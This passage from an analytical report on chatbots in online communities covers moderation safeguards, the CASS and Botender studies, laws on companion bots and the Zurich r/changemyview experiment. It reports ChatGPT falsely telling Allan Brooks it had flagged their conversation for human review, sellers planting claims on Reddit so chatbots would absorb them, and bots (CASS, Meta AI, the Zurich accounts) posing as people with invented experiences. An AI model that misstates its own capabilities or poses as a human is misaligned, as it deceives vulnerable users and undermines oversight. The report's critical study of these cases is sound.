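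An LLM can also act as the classifier. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, describes Reddit's Rules Hub, which judges whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rule instead of looking for particular words. Moderators write the rules, try them on old posts, and choose whether the software reports a suspected violation, holds it back or removes it. They can also read a log of its decisions. Reddit developed the tool with moderators from more than 700 communities, but said it was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. Unlike a word list, such a tool can take context into account, but it can make the same kinds of errors as other LLMs.

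### Stored answers and retrieved documents

Stored answers give the operator complete control over the wording, but they make the conversation somewhat worse, as Catherine's regulars complained. Their main weakness in a health forum is that they may not cover every high-stakes question. Stanley and Lettie warn that these questions may be hard to identify in advance, and any that nobody expected go to the LLM. They suggest using an LLM to draft many varied answers and having people approve each one before the bot goes live. This reduces the work of writing answers, but the bot still has no stored answers to unexpected questions.

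Retrieval covers more questions. The software searches a collection of documents, puts the best matches in the prompt and tells the LLM to base its reply on them. This helps with local facts, such as a server's rules, which the LLM is otherwise likely to invent. However, the LLM may still misstate the documents, and the search is more likely to miss relevant material as the collection grows. A link to the source lets members check the reply, though Stanley and Lettie note that people may trust the reply without opening the link.

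The documents a chatbot retrieves also have to be reliable, as Reddit's answer about kratom showed. Sellers can even plant bad advice in them. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that, according to moderators of a biohacking forum, sellers of peptides and hormone treatments were secretly posting there so that chatbots would pick up their claims. A community bot is safer if it retrieves only from pages that the moderators have written or checked.

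Some operators rely on a disclaimer instead. New York City added one after its chatbot gave businesses answers that conflicted with the city's policies. Stanley and Lettie report that controlled studies don't support the idea that website disclaimers make people use chatbots more responsibly. They say cautious wording in the chatbot's replies may work better.

### Human approval and the CASS experiment

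A person who reads each reply before it is posted can catch problems that no filter would recognize, but this delays replies and adds labor. CASS, the bot on the pregnancy forum, reduced the delay with a weaker form of approval. The software showed each reply to an operator for ten seconds, then posted it unless the operator pressed a key and typed a replacement.

Wang and colleagues tested the bot, CASS, for seven days in August 2019. They had found that about 18% of posts in the forum never got a response, and they worried about the effect on women already under stress. CASS was older and much smaller than GPT-3, but it also composed its own sentences, having learned from 81,000 pairs of posts and replies in the forum. During the test, the software picked out 3,445 posts that seemed to seek sympathy or share daily life and had gone ten minutes without an answer. The bot replied once to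 each of 1,728 posts, chosen at random, and did not reply to the other 1,717.

Two operators watched the bot for 16 hours a day, from 8 a.m. to midnight, and found nothing that they needed to stop. The work was slow, because the bot produced only about 250 replies a day. Even if the operators had seen every reply, a week without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 580. They may have missed some replies, because an exchange reproduced in the paper suggests that the bot also posted when nobody was on duty. In it, a member complained of being awake at 3 a.m. and the bot wished her a good sleep.

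Whether a reply is approved also depends on what the reviewer counts as a failure. In a sample of CASS's output from before the test, a mother wrote that her baby slept badly and she was exhausted, and the bot answered, "Same here." CASS had a human-sounding name and a profile picture, and the researchers told members only afterward that it was a program. They acknowledge that such a reply might seem strange from a machine. People objected to the same kind of false sympathy when Meta AI said it had a disabled child, but a reviewer looking for insults or dangerous advice would have approved CASS's reply.

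| Result over seven days | With the bot | Without the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported to have no reply from another member | 433 of 1,728 (25%) | 595 of 1,717 (35%) |
| Original posters who came back and commented | 759 (44%) | 536 (31%) |
| Tone more positive than in the first post, among those who came back | 48% | 38% |
| Tone more negative, among those who came back | 14% | 18% |
| Average replies from other members, in threads that had any | 7.6 | 6.3 |

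The results are encouraging but limited for the women who posted. More of them returned to the thread when the bot had answered, and more of those who returned sounded happier. The woman who couldn't sleep wrote that she wanted to hug the bot. But the coders judged the tone of a single comment, which may reflect politeness more than relief, and only for the women who came back. The posts in the bot's group had also started slightly more negative, which left more room for improvement. And the women thought a person had answered them, so a bot labeled as a bot might do less well.

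The evidence on wider participation is much weaker. The differences in the number of replies and the number of people taking part (about five against four) were not statistically significant, though Wang and colleagues conclude that the bot encouraged other members to join in. They also report that the second reply came sooner after the first when the bot had replied first (349 minutes instead of 462). They call this difference significant, but the test statistic they give (1.43) is too small for that.

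Comparing second replies also makes the bot look better than it should, because in the group without the bot, the first reply already came from a person. That reply came 254 minutes after the post on average. In the bot's group, the next reply came 349 minutes after the bot's, about six hours after the post. By these averages, women whom the bot answered waited longer to hear from a person.

Another inconsistency raises the same doubt. If 433 posts in the bot's group had no reply from another member, 1,295 must have had one, but the comparison of replies per thread covers only 997. In the other group the two figures match almost exactly. If 997 is correct, 42% of the posts that the bot answered got no reply from another member, compared with 35% of the rest, and the bot would have discouraged people from answering. Wang and colleagues do not explain the gap. CASS therefore shows that a bot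 can give a quick and welcome reply, but it is not evidence that bots bring a community's members together.

### Rate limits, deletion and the off switch

A rate limit caps how many replies the bot posts in an hour or a day. Cutting a bot from 1,000 replies a day to 100 should reduce its bad replies by about nine-tenths, although each remaining reply is as risky as before. A limit for each member also makes it harder for one person to keep prompting the bot until it says something vile. However, rate limits may stop the bot from replying at the busiest time of day.

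Moderators can delete a bad reply after it is posted, but they have to act quickly because a notification may already have sent the text to somebody's phone. Reddit now delays reply notifications by a few seconds in communities that use its content filters, so that a reply removed in that time doesn't trigger one. An LLM bot's operator should also delete the reply from the bot's stored conversation.

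Deletion doesn't help people who have already believed a false answer. A correction in the same thread reaches some of them. Stanley and Lettie describe a medical chatbot that answers at once, marks its answer as unverified and updates the mark after an expert has checked the answer. Readers can see whether the answer has been checked, but somebody may act on it before the check.

The off switch is the only measure that works on a failure nobody foresaw. It is most useful if the moderator on duty can use it, since the operator may be asleep. Turning the bot off also removes everything good about it, including the company of a character some members are fond of. A better design has two switches, one that stops the LLM but leaves the stored answers running, and another that stops everything. Both depend on somebody noticing the problem, as the researcher watching BabyBot would have.

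### Members who write the bot's instructions

The measures so far depend on an operator or moderator knowing what the community wants. Botender, the Discord system that Kuo and colleagues tested, lets members decide together what they want from the bot. A member proposes a task in ordinary language, giving a trigger (when the bot should respond) and an action (what it should do). On one server, the trigger was angry language and the action was to talk like an old-time cowboy calming his horse.

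Botender then uses separate sets of LLM prompts to check the proposal for ambiguous phrases, wording that is too narrow, and effects that might harm the community, such as discouraging newcomers. For each weakness it finds, it generates a message that a member might send, runs the proposed bot on it, and checks whether the reply illustrates the problem. It shows members the five cases most likely to make them think or disagree.

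Members vote on whether the bot's reply in each case is good or bad and can discuss it in a linked thread. Anyone taking part can edit the instructions. After each edit, Botender reruns the saved cases so that fixing one problem doesn't bring back another unnoticed. A proposal needs three votes in favor before members can put it into use, though a community can change that number.

Kuo and colleagues first asked 90 people recruited online to compare these cases with ordinary computer-generated tests. Each person saw one bot's instructions and five cases of each kind, without knowing which were which. Most chose Botender's set as more useful for improving the bot. Reviewers said that the ordinary tests mainly showed the bot doing its job correctly.

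In the five-day trial, 31 people on servers of 5 to 429 members made 137 proposals and put 69 tasks into use. The software generated 95% of the 800 test cases they saved. Specific cases prompted 59% of their edits, and general concerns prompted 37%. The cases sometimes changed a group's mind. One group became reluctant to approve a "gaslighting" bot after seeing it dismiss people's feelings, and another accepted a task that mentioned religion after seeing respectful examples.

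All but one participant wanted to keep using Botender. But each received $100 and had to work on at least one proposal a day, so the trial doesn't show whether volunteers would keep doing this work. Only six people took part on the largest server. Participants were less sure that the cases exposed disagreement (5.45 on a scale of 1 to 7) than that the cases helped improve the bot (6.31). One group said its members all thought alike anyway.

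Botender gives members control over a bot's purpose and manner, but much less control over rare failures. A bot that fails once in 1,000 replies would pass five tests more than 99% of the time, and Kuo and colleagues did not count bad replies after members put the tasks into use. Botender handles each message separately, without the earlier conversation, which probably makes it safer because its replies can't drift over a long exchange. Many participants asked for a bot that could follow whole conversations, which would remove that protection.

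### What platforms let moderators turn off

Communities have the most control on Discord, where an administrator must install a bot such as Botender and can remove it. They have less when the platform supplies the bot. Meta let Facebook administrators turn its bot off, but in October 2025 Reddit's moderators could not turn off the site's AI answers. Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* reports that moderators of health forums could not flag dangerous answers either, and that one moderator saw the feature give potentially dangerous advice about fever in newborns.

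Reddit soon changed where the answers appeared, which fixed the most visible problem across the whole site. No group of moderators could have done that. The change did not satisfy the moderators of the family doctors' forum. Their only tool was a warning, and Slashdot found that they were still using a notice at the top of the forum to tell members to "disregard anything it says".

Reddit has since given moderators more power over members than over its own AI features. Rules Hub applies to posts and comments, and in June 2026 the company gave moderators several settings for who could post video comments. Its notes from June to October on AI summaries of products and trending topics mention no setting for moderators. One may exist, but communities can't assume so.

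The platform can also withdraw the tools that communities run for themselves. Reddit plans to end public access to its data interface in March 2027, and developers whose bots use it must move them to the company's own system. Reddit says it wants to reduce scraping and automated abuse. Communities could lose bots that no longer have a developer, and Reddit has asked moderators to report any bot whose maintainer they can't identify.

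How much control people want to give software depends on the group. Nayak, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Group Rules with AI*, showed hypothetical moderation tools to 20 administrators of WhatsApp groups in India. Those who ran large, formal groups liked the idea of AI that suggested rules and summarized problems. Those who ran groups of friends or relatives thought it unnecessary or even harmful to relationships, so no platform-wide setting could suit all the administrators. Many administrators also wanted members to have a say in the rules.

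A platform or model developer can fix a flaw everywhere at once and has the staff to test for it. But a joke that is harmless on a gaming server would be cruel in a bereavement group, and the community is better placed to judge that. The platform should therefore make the model as safe as it can, but let moderators decide whether a bot appears in their space at all.

### A health forum with one moderator on duty

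The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate which measures one volunteer moderator can sustain. A support forum for people with a chronic illness has 5,000 members. Volunteers take turns as the only moderator on duty, and nobody is on duty overnight. Members send the forum's chatbot 200 messages a day. Of these, 120 are about the forum and its services, 70 are ordinary health questions, and 10 are urgent, such as a question about an overdose or a mention of suicide.

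Having a volunteer approve generated answers to the health questions isn't practical. At two minutes each, 70 answers a day would take more than two hours, and the volunteer may not be qualified to judge them. Moderation was already hard before chatbots, and *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* cites earlier research on stress and burnout among moderators. The incidents Stanley and Lettie describe include thousands of wrong ChatGPT answers that overwhelmed the volunteers who check quality on the programming site Stack Overflow. The bot should therefore decline health questions and leave them to members.

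| Measure | Setting in this forum | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Channel limit | One public channel, no private messages, replies only when tagged | Members copy a wrong answer into other threads |
| Topic classifier | Sends urgent messages to a stored reply and alerts the moderator | Some urgent messages look ordinary |
| Stored answers | Emergency contacts, and a polite refusal for health questions | The reply may feel cold, or may not fit the person's country |
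| Retrieval | Forum questions only, from pages the moderators wrote | The bot picks the wrong page or misstates the right one |
| Output filters | A word list and a classifier | Polite false statements get through |
| Rate limit | Ten generated replies an hour | The bot is silent at busy times |
| Off switch | Stops the LLM overnight and whenever a moderator chooses | A bad reply stays up until somebody notices |

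The topic classifier is the most worrying measure. If it were right 86% of the time, like the one in CASS, it would miss one or two of the ten urgent messages each day. It would also raise about 27 false alarms among the other 190 messages, three for every real one. Volunteers may then start to ignore the alarms. A current model should do better than a small classifier from 2019, but the moderators should test it on their own forum's old posts before relying on it. They should also set it to miss fewer urgent messages, even if it raises more false alarms, because an unnecessary list of emergency contacts does little harm.

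Retrieval errors would be less dangerous but perhaps as frequent. If the bot misstated a page in one answer out of a hundred, it would post a false statement about the forum roughly once a day. Having it quote the relevant passage and link to the page, without a summary, would prevent most of these errors. It would also make the bot duller, but that matters little for simple questions such as how to change a password.

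Members could help write and test the stored answers, as Botender's users did. Three votes would be far too few to accept a change in a forum of 5,000, and a popular answer may still be medically unsafe. A moderator should therefore approve every change, and a clinician should check anything about treatment.

The stored reply for urgent messages should stay on overnight, because people wrote it and it needs no supervision, but the LLM should be turned off. Even during the day, a moderator who checked once an hour could miss up to ten bad replies under this rate limit. If the volunteers can't check that often, the forum should use only stored replies.

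## Measures that limit dependence on a chatbot

A chatbot can become a lonely member's main companion even if it never posts anything false or abusive. Operators can try to limit this dependence by changing how the bot presents itself, how long people can use it or who may use it. Lawmakers have adopted several of these measures faster than researchers have tested them. As a result, much of the evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

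### Telling people that the bot is a machine

Disclosing that a chatbot is a program is supposed to make people hold back emotionally, because they know they aren't talking to a person. Disclosure does prevent deception, and a label would have told the women on the pregnancy forum that CASS was a program.

Telling users that a chatbot is a program is a weak defense against attachment, because people can bond with a chatbot even when they know this. Repeating the reminder every few hours will probably add little. Freire and colleagues call the tendency to perceive a mind in fluent text "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

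Repeated reminders might even hurt isolated users. If a woman confides in a chatbot because she has nobody else, each reminder that it isn't a person would also remind her that she is alone. If one arrived just after she mentioned suicide, she might take it as a rejection and stop talking. This is an argument, not an experimental finding, and the same reminder might help someone who has begun to believe that a character is real. It may therefore be better to time reminders by what the user is going through than to send them at fixed intervals. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) quotes an academic, Liu Xiaochun, who wants systems to step in when users start to confuse virtual connections with real relationships. Software would have to detect that confusion, and it will sometimes make mistakes.

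### Breaks and time limits

A break reminder interrupts habitual use long enough for the user to decide whether to continue, while a hard limit removes that choice. Chu and colleagues recommend pauses as a guardrail and compare them to the boundaries people need in human relationships.

Current laws set high thresholds. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a reminder at least every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. China requires one after two hours of continuous use. Adam's Law, a newer California act reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), will by default limit minors to one hour per session and two hours per day. In Fang and colleagues' trial, the heaviest user averaged nearly 28 minutes a day, so on an ordinary day none of these rules would have affected any participant. They may still help people who use chatbots far more.

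It is also unclear how much people gain from using chatbots less, since stopping helped only slightly in Zhao and colleagues' trial. Users who reach the daily limit in Adam's Law can switch to another operator's chatbot, because the limit covers only chatbots under one operator's control. An operator who sets a limit should warn users before their time runs out, since a warning reduced feelings of loss in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

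A simpler measure is to stop chatbots from using guilt and similar tactics when a user says goodbye, as some companion apps do. Removing those tactics doesn't affect a user who wants to stay. Under Adam's Law, chatbots may not discourage minors from taking breaks or suggest that they need to return often, and push notifications must be off by default.

### Limits on memory

Memory gives a user and a bot a shared past, so users should form weaker bonds with a bot that lacks it. Adam's Law turns off memory between conversations for minors unless a parent changes the setting. A New York law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), goes further by barring a chatbot from using personal matters that a user mentioned more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session, unless the operator has established that the user is an adult.

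The evidence for these limits is indirect. Chen and colleagues' interviews suggest that a chatbot's memory matters to people who are already attached to it, but removing that memory may cause them the distress the measure is meant to prevent. Building the chatbot without a long memory from the start avoids this problem.

Giving users control over what a chatbot stores might increase their dependence on it. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. For each of four controls out of a set of nine, such as a memory switch, participants imagined a chatbot with that control added and rated whether it would make them more willing to discuss a problem like anxiety. The option to delete what they had said raised willingness most, although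 many doubted that deletion would really work.

A delete button could therefore lead people to confide more. Confiding more isn't bad in itself, and the survey didn't measure actual behavior or dependence. But an operator should not assume that a privacy control also keeps users from relying on the bot too much.

Limiting a chatbot's memory can also be dangerous, because a chatbot that cannot use what a user said about suicide last night cannot ask about it today. Adam's Law allows chatbots to keep using information needed for a child's safety, but New York's twelve-hour rule has no such exception.

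### Claims of feeling, flattery and romance

The best experimental evidence concerns the bot's manner. Kirk and colleagues' trial showed that warmth affects attachment, but the warmer and colder versions differed in several ways, so the trial does not show how much attachment would fall if an operator removed only the bot's claims to have feelings. Attachment was strongest with the moderately warm versions, so making an extremely warm character slightly less warm could increase attachment. Making it cold would probably work better, but users would feel less understood.

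Adam's Law requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot that talks with minors from claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, claiming special understanding based on a unique relationship, praising the child excessively, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The chatbot also may not ask for gifts or purchases by saying they are necessary to maintain the relationship. This ban is the easiest to defend, because it would be wrong to seek money through a false claim of need even if no one became dependent.

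Operators can test whether a model follows such rules. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for companionship behavior, labels replies that present the chatbot as better than human company or try to keep the user talking. It also labels replies in which the chatbot resists being treated as a person or directs the user to a human. The benchmark doesn't measure how these replies affect users, so a chatbot could do well on it and still have users who can't stop using it.

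Declining romantic role-play prevents one kind of bond from forming. This is much easier to do from the start, since Replika's users took a sudden refusal as rejection by a partner. Adam's Law bars chatbots from expressing or simulating romantic interest in minors. China bans AI romantic partners and virtual relatives for minors, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026).

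### Pointing to human help

Referring a user to another person is useful if that person can give the user something the chatbot cannot. Li and colleagues' trial, in which a fellow student helped more than a chatbot, supports the idea that people can. But the researchers found a partner for each student, and a user whose chatbot suggests calling a friend may not have a friend to call.

Referrals also fail when nobody receives them. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyzes more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks's belief that the fate of the world depended on him. When he realized what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT told him it had flagged the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support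 team, whose first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him.

Adler recommends giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. This would have helped Brooks more than a label, since he wanted to know what the machine could do. Moderators are close by in an online community, but the bot's software has to be able to alert them. If Moss, the gardening server's bot, cannot do that, its stored reply to a member in crisis should give a crisis line and make clear that no moderator has seen the message.

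### Keeping minors out

Excluding minors removes a group that many people consider especially vulnerable. Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which more than 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI. The survey cannot show whether chatbots caused this preference or attracted children who already had it. The effect of excluding minors is just as uncertain, because Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors had no comparison group.

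Excluding minors also requires checking adults' ages. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators can often rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system. They will need another method in a web browser, and California's proposed regulations don't accept a user's own statement of age. The permitted methods include estimating age from a face and checking government identification. An adult who wants to talk privately about loneliness may be reluctant to use either method.

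### What companies publish about reliance

Kwesi and colleagues report that over 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, so OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% show potentially heightened attachment would mean about 1.2 million people. The estimate predates GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The self-harm tests that OpenAI reports for newer models measure whether replies are safe, not users' attachment.

Companies may be able to detect some severe cases. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, which suggests that OpenAI could have noticed the problem well before Brooks did. One case does not show how many harmless conversations the same tools would flag.

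New laws will produce more information, but little of it will be about dependence. From July 2027, Senate Bill 243 requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A rise in that number could mean more distress, more users or better detection. Adam's Law requires independent audits and a public child safety policy, but keeps the audit reports confidential. Companies could publish a more useful figure by asking users whether they have tried and failed to cut back, and repeating the survey after each major update.

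### The law in December 2026

In the United States, most of the rules come from states. Congress has done little to regulate AI, and President Trump has warned states not to regulate it, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. New York's older law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), covers adults as well as minors.

| Law | When it applies | Which bots it covers | Main rules on dependence |
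|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 243 | Since January 2026 | Bots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Notice if people would think the bot was human; crisis protocol; reminders for known minors |
| California, Adam's Law | Mostly from July 2027 | The same bots, with most duties only where minors are allowed | Time and memory limits; no claims of feeling, romance or encouragement of reliance |
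| New York, 2025 law | Already in force | Bots that remember users, ask unprompted about feelings and sustain personal conversations | Notice at the start and every three hours; crisis protocol |
| New York, S. 9051-B | From January 1, 2027 | Nearly any generative AI that holds a conversation | Twelve banned features for minors and users of unchecked age |
| EU AI Act | Since August 2, 2026 | AI systems that interact directly with people | Notice that it is AI, unless that is obvious |
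| China's interim measures | Since July 15, 2026 | Services offering sustained emotional interaction | Two-hour reminders; warnings when dependence appears |

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law. When it takes effect on January 1, 2027, it removes Senate Bill 243's rules for minors, but most of the rules that replace them start six months later. Until then, California appears to require neither the old three-hour reminder nor the new time limits. Once the new rules apply, an operator who finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

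New York's new law has stricter content rules. Among other things, it bans flattery, personal opinions from the bot, and suggestions that the bot is a human character. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, which raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

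Colorado's 2026 chatbot law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong. Kwesi and colleagues report that Illinois and Nevada have banned AI from providing mental health treatment. Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults.

Five Chinese agencies published the country's measures on April 10, 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, explains that providers may not make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a goal of the service. In response to the rules, the chatbot services Doubao and Qwen withdrew agents that users had created before the rules took effect, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). People attached to those characters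 may have suffered the kind of loss that follows any sudden closure.

### Whether these laws cover a bot in a group

None of the definitions requires a private conversation. The EU's duty applies to bots in shared channels as well as in apps, though a clear "bot" label beside the name may make it obvious that users are talking to a bot. China's rules probably cover a group character that offers sustained emotional interaction, but not one that only answers homework questions.

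California's Senate Bill 243 defines a companion chatbot more by its abilities than by its purpose. Eichen and Leong read the definition as covering any system that can recall past interactions and meet a user's social needs when prompted. Moss would probably fit this definition if it remembered regulars and chatted with them about their lives. David might not, because he remembers only five rounds. The bill exempts video game bots only if they are a feature of the game and cannot hold a conversation about anything else, so Catherine would not have been exempt.

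New York's 2025 law is narrower, applying only to systems that simulate a sustained relationship by doing all three things listed in the table. A bot that replies only when a member tags it is unlikely to ask unprompted questions about feelings, so the law probably doesn't cover it.

New York's new law is likely to affect many more community bots. It covers generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", and its exception for research and technical help applies only if the bot cannot respond on other topics. The PETSc bot might have to refuse small talk to qualify. A bot that plays a human character, as David did, could break the law when it interacts with any New York user whose age the operator has not properly checked. The law does not specify whether someone who watches Neuro-sama's livestream without writing to the character is a user.

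Both states' newer laws can also apply to individuals. Adam's Law defines an operator as a person who makes a companion chatbot available, and exempts certain colleges and employers but not hobbyists. New York's definition expressly includes individuals. A volunteer who runs a character bot on a small server may therefore have duties written with large companies in mind. Prosecutors may have little interest in such a person, but the volunteer could still face a $25,000 penalty.

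### Adults who choose the bond

Adults can reasonably object that their choice of company is their own business. In a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions, included in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity. Users of Replika and ChatGPT in *Digital Companionship* (2025) said they had gained confidence that often carried over to their dealings with people. About a third also reported negative consequences, including shame about the relationship. A rule that removed warmth and memory from every companion would take something valuable from the other two-thirds, and perhaps from some of that third.

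Companies arguably shape people's choice to form a bond with a chatbot, since they decide how warm a character is and how easy it is to leave. Some people also form these bonds without intending to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research showing that people sometimes form relationships with ordinary AI assistants while using them for work.

Commercial influence on users justifies fewer restrictions than supporters of this argument might want. Novelists and pub landlords also try to bring people back, and their customers still make real choices. Companies' influence is a good reason to ban chatbots from making users feel guilty for leaving, falsely claiming to need them, or making it hard to quit, because an adult who wants a bond with a chatbot loses nothing without these tactics. But it doesn't justify forbidding a chatbot character that someone would still choose after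 learning how it works and how it might harm them.

California and New York mostly set strict limits for minors and lighter rules for users known to be adults. The drawback is that adults may have to prove their age. China's measures against inducing dependence also apply to adults, which leaves them less choice.

The objection applies only weakly to a community's own rules, because members of a server with a plain bot can still use a companion app elsewhere. A state law can remove that option for everybody.

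### Settings for a whole group

Operators can rarely adjust a public channel for each reader. If a server has members of all ages and nobody has verified those ages, the simplest approach is to give everyone the protections meant for minors, which Adam's Law expressly allows. The best measures to start with hardly affect contented members. The bot shouldn't start private conversations, play anyone's romantic partner or claim to suffer when people leave. Adults who want romantic role-play can look for it elsewhere.

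Time limits are harder to apply in a group. A member who posts every ten minutes all evening may never register as being in a continuous session, and closing the channel after two hours would cut off people who had just arrived. A daily cap on the chatbot's replies to each member works better. It also leaves more of the conversation to other people, although it won't limit how long someone spends reading.

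A chatbot should remember information about the server's activities, but not personal matters that members confide. It is useful for Moss to remember that the seed swap is in March, but if it remembers that a member's father is ill, it may mention this in front of people who didn't know.

Reminders to take a break would be kinder as private messages from a moderator. A public reminder singles out one member and could cause shame, which users already report as a harm. A permanent label embarrasses nobody because it isn't aimed at one member.

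Moderators may also notice what software misses, such as a regular who used to help beginners and now talks only to the bot. But they see only public activity and can easily mistake enthusiasm for decline. Automatic detection would not solve this. If OpenAI's 0.15% figure applied to a server of 5,000 members, seven or eight would show signs of heightened attachment. A program that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about 50 false alarms.

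A moderator who worries that a member depends too much on the chatbot should ask how the member is doing, without diagnosing them or cutting off their access to the bot. Inviting the member to help with a community activity, such as a seed swap, may do more good than another warning about AI. If the member says they are fine, the moderator should normally accept that, unless the member has talked about harming themselves.

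## The case for and against putting chatbots in communities

A moderator can look out for a member who leans too heavily on a bot, but some people would rather keep the bot out altogether. They could argue like this:

1. Nobody can rule out that an LLM bot will post something seriously harmful.
2. Some members will become dependent on it.
3. Members who never chose the bot bear part of the risk.
4. The benefits are too small to justify these risks.
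5. Safer alternatives would provide most of the benefits.
6. Therefore nobody should put an LLM bot in a community.

Nobody can rule out a serious failure by a bot that can discuss anything, just as nobody can rule one out by a new human member. How often the bot fails and who is there when it does matter more. A wrong answer about an overdose could kill someone, while one about a video game might waste a player's evening.

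The claim that some members will become dependent on a chatbot is probably true of a very large community over several years. But the trials found small average effects and studied private chats, so nobody knows how many members a group bot would affect. On a server of thirty friends with a bot that speaks only when tagged, it may be that nobody becomes dependent. Saying that some members "may" become dependent is easier to defend, but it weakens the argument.

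### Consent to a bot in a shared space

People who join a community accept some risk from each other, but those who joined before the chatbot was added did not agree to any risk from it. How serious an objection this is depends on how the chatbot was added.

*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) distinguishes consent to a bot's presence from consent to its processing of everyone's messages. Borges built an assistant called Liv, gave it a phone number and a personality based on his own, and added it to his WhatsApp and Signal groups for two months. One friend was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photo of her baby. She knew Liv was there, but nobody had told her that the photo was now in a memory store belonging to one member of the group. The evidence is one builder's account of his own friends and twelve interviews, so it does not show how common such misunderstandings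 are. But the distinction matters in any group, because muting a bot's replies does not stop it from reading a member's messages.

An operator can narrow the gap by having the bot read messages only when someone calls on it. The chatbot in *Remini* (2025), a study of loved ones sharing memories, worked this way, but some participants wanted it to join in unprompted, which would have required it to follow the whole conversation. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on how assistants affect people other than their users, found that existing safeguards mostly control what the assistant captures or shares. Letting everyone present negotiate the assistant's role is still largely a proposal.

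Consent is weakest when a platform adds a bot by default. Willison (2024), in *AI chatbots are intruding into online communities*, called Meta AI's replies in Facebook groups "unwanted, unreviewed AI generated text". Administrators could turn that bot off, but those who left it on may not have known the setting existed. Staying in the group is also poor evidence of consent if leaving means losing contact with its members.

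Moderators who add a bot at least know the group, and members can complain to them. That makes their decision more legitimate, but it doesn't mean the members have consented. Many of the WhatsApp administrators whom Nayak and colleagues interviewed felt they had no right to decide alone to give AI access to a group's messages. They wanted members to agree explicitly and to be able to change their minds.

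A members' vote is better still, although it binds people who voted against the bot, missed the vote or joined later. They can sometimes leave, and a Discord user in *A Party That Never Stops* (2025) pointed out that people can "just join a different server with the same topic". That works for a popular game, but a rare disease may have only one active forum. A vote can reasonably decide whether the bot is present, but each member should be able to keep their own messages from it, as BabyBot's members could.

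When somebody secretly adds a bot to a community, members cannot object, opt out, leave in response, or take its claims less seriously because they come from a bot.

### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich joined these debates using AI accounts that posed as people. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that the forum has over 3.8 million members and that the AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments.

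According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), the system generated sixteen possible replies to each post, used an LLM to rank them, and posted the top-ranked one after a random delay. Some replies were personalized using another LLM's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their earlier posts.

Jaidka and Ahmed also analyzed 1,532 of the comments, which moderators released later. In 657 of them (43%), the account claimed an identity or experience of its own. The moderators' announcement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the personas.

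The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March, after it had ended. They apologized for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, but argued that the question was important and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. They said they had read every comment to make sure it was not harmful. Yet the moderators quote one comment that is a first-person account of statutory rape. Human review could not prevent the deception because the researchers intended to deceive users.

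The moderators complained to the university and told members on April 26, 2025. They called the forum "a decidedly human space" and said they would have refused permission. About 1,500 comments followed, some about trust, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Fiesler called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members suspected they were debating bots.

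The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before future experiments. But it called the risks minimal and said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the ethics board had advised the researchers to follow the forum's rules. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's top lawyer then said the company was considering legal action, and that the university said the results would not be published.

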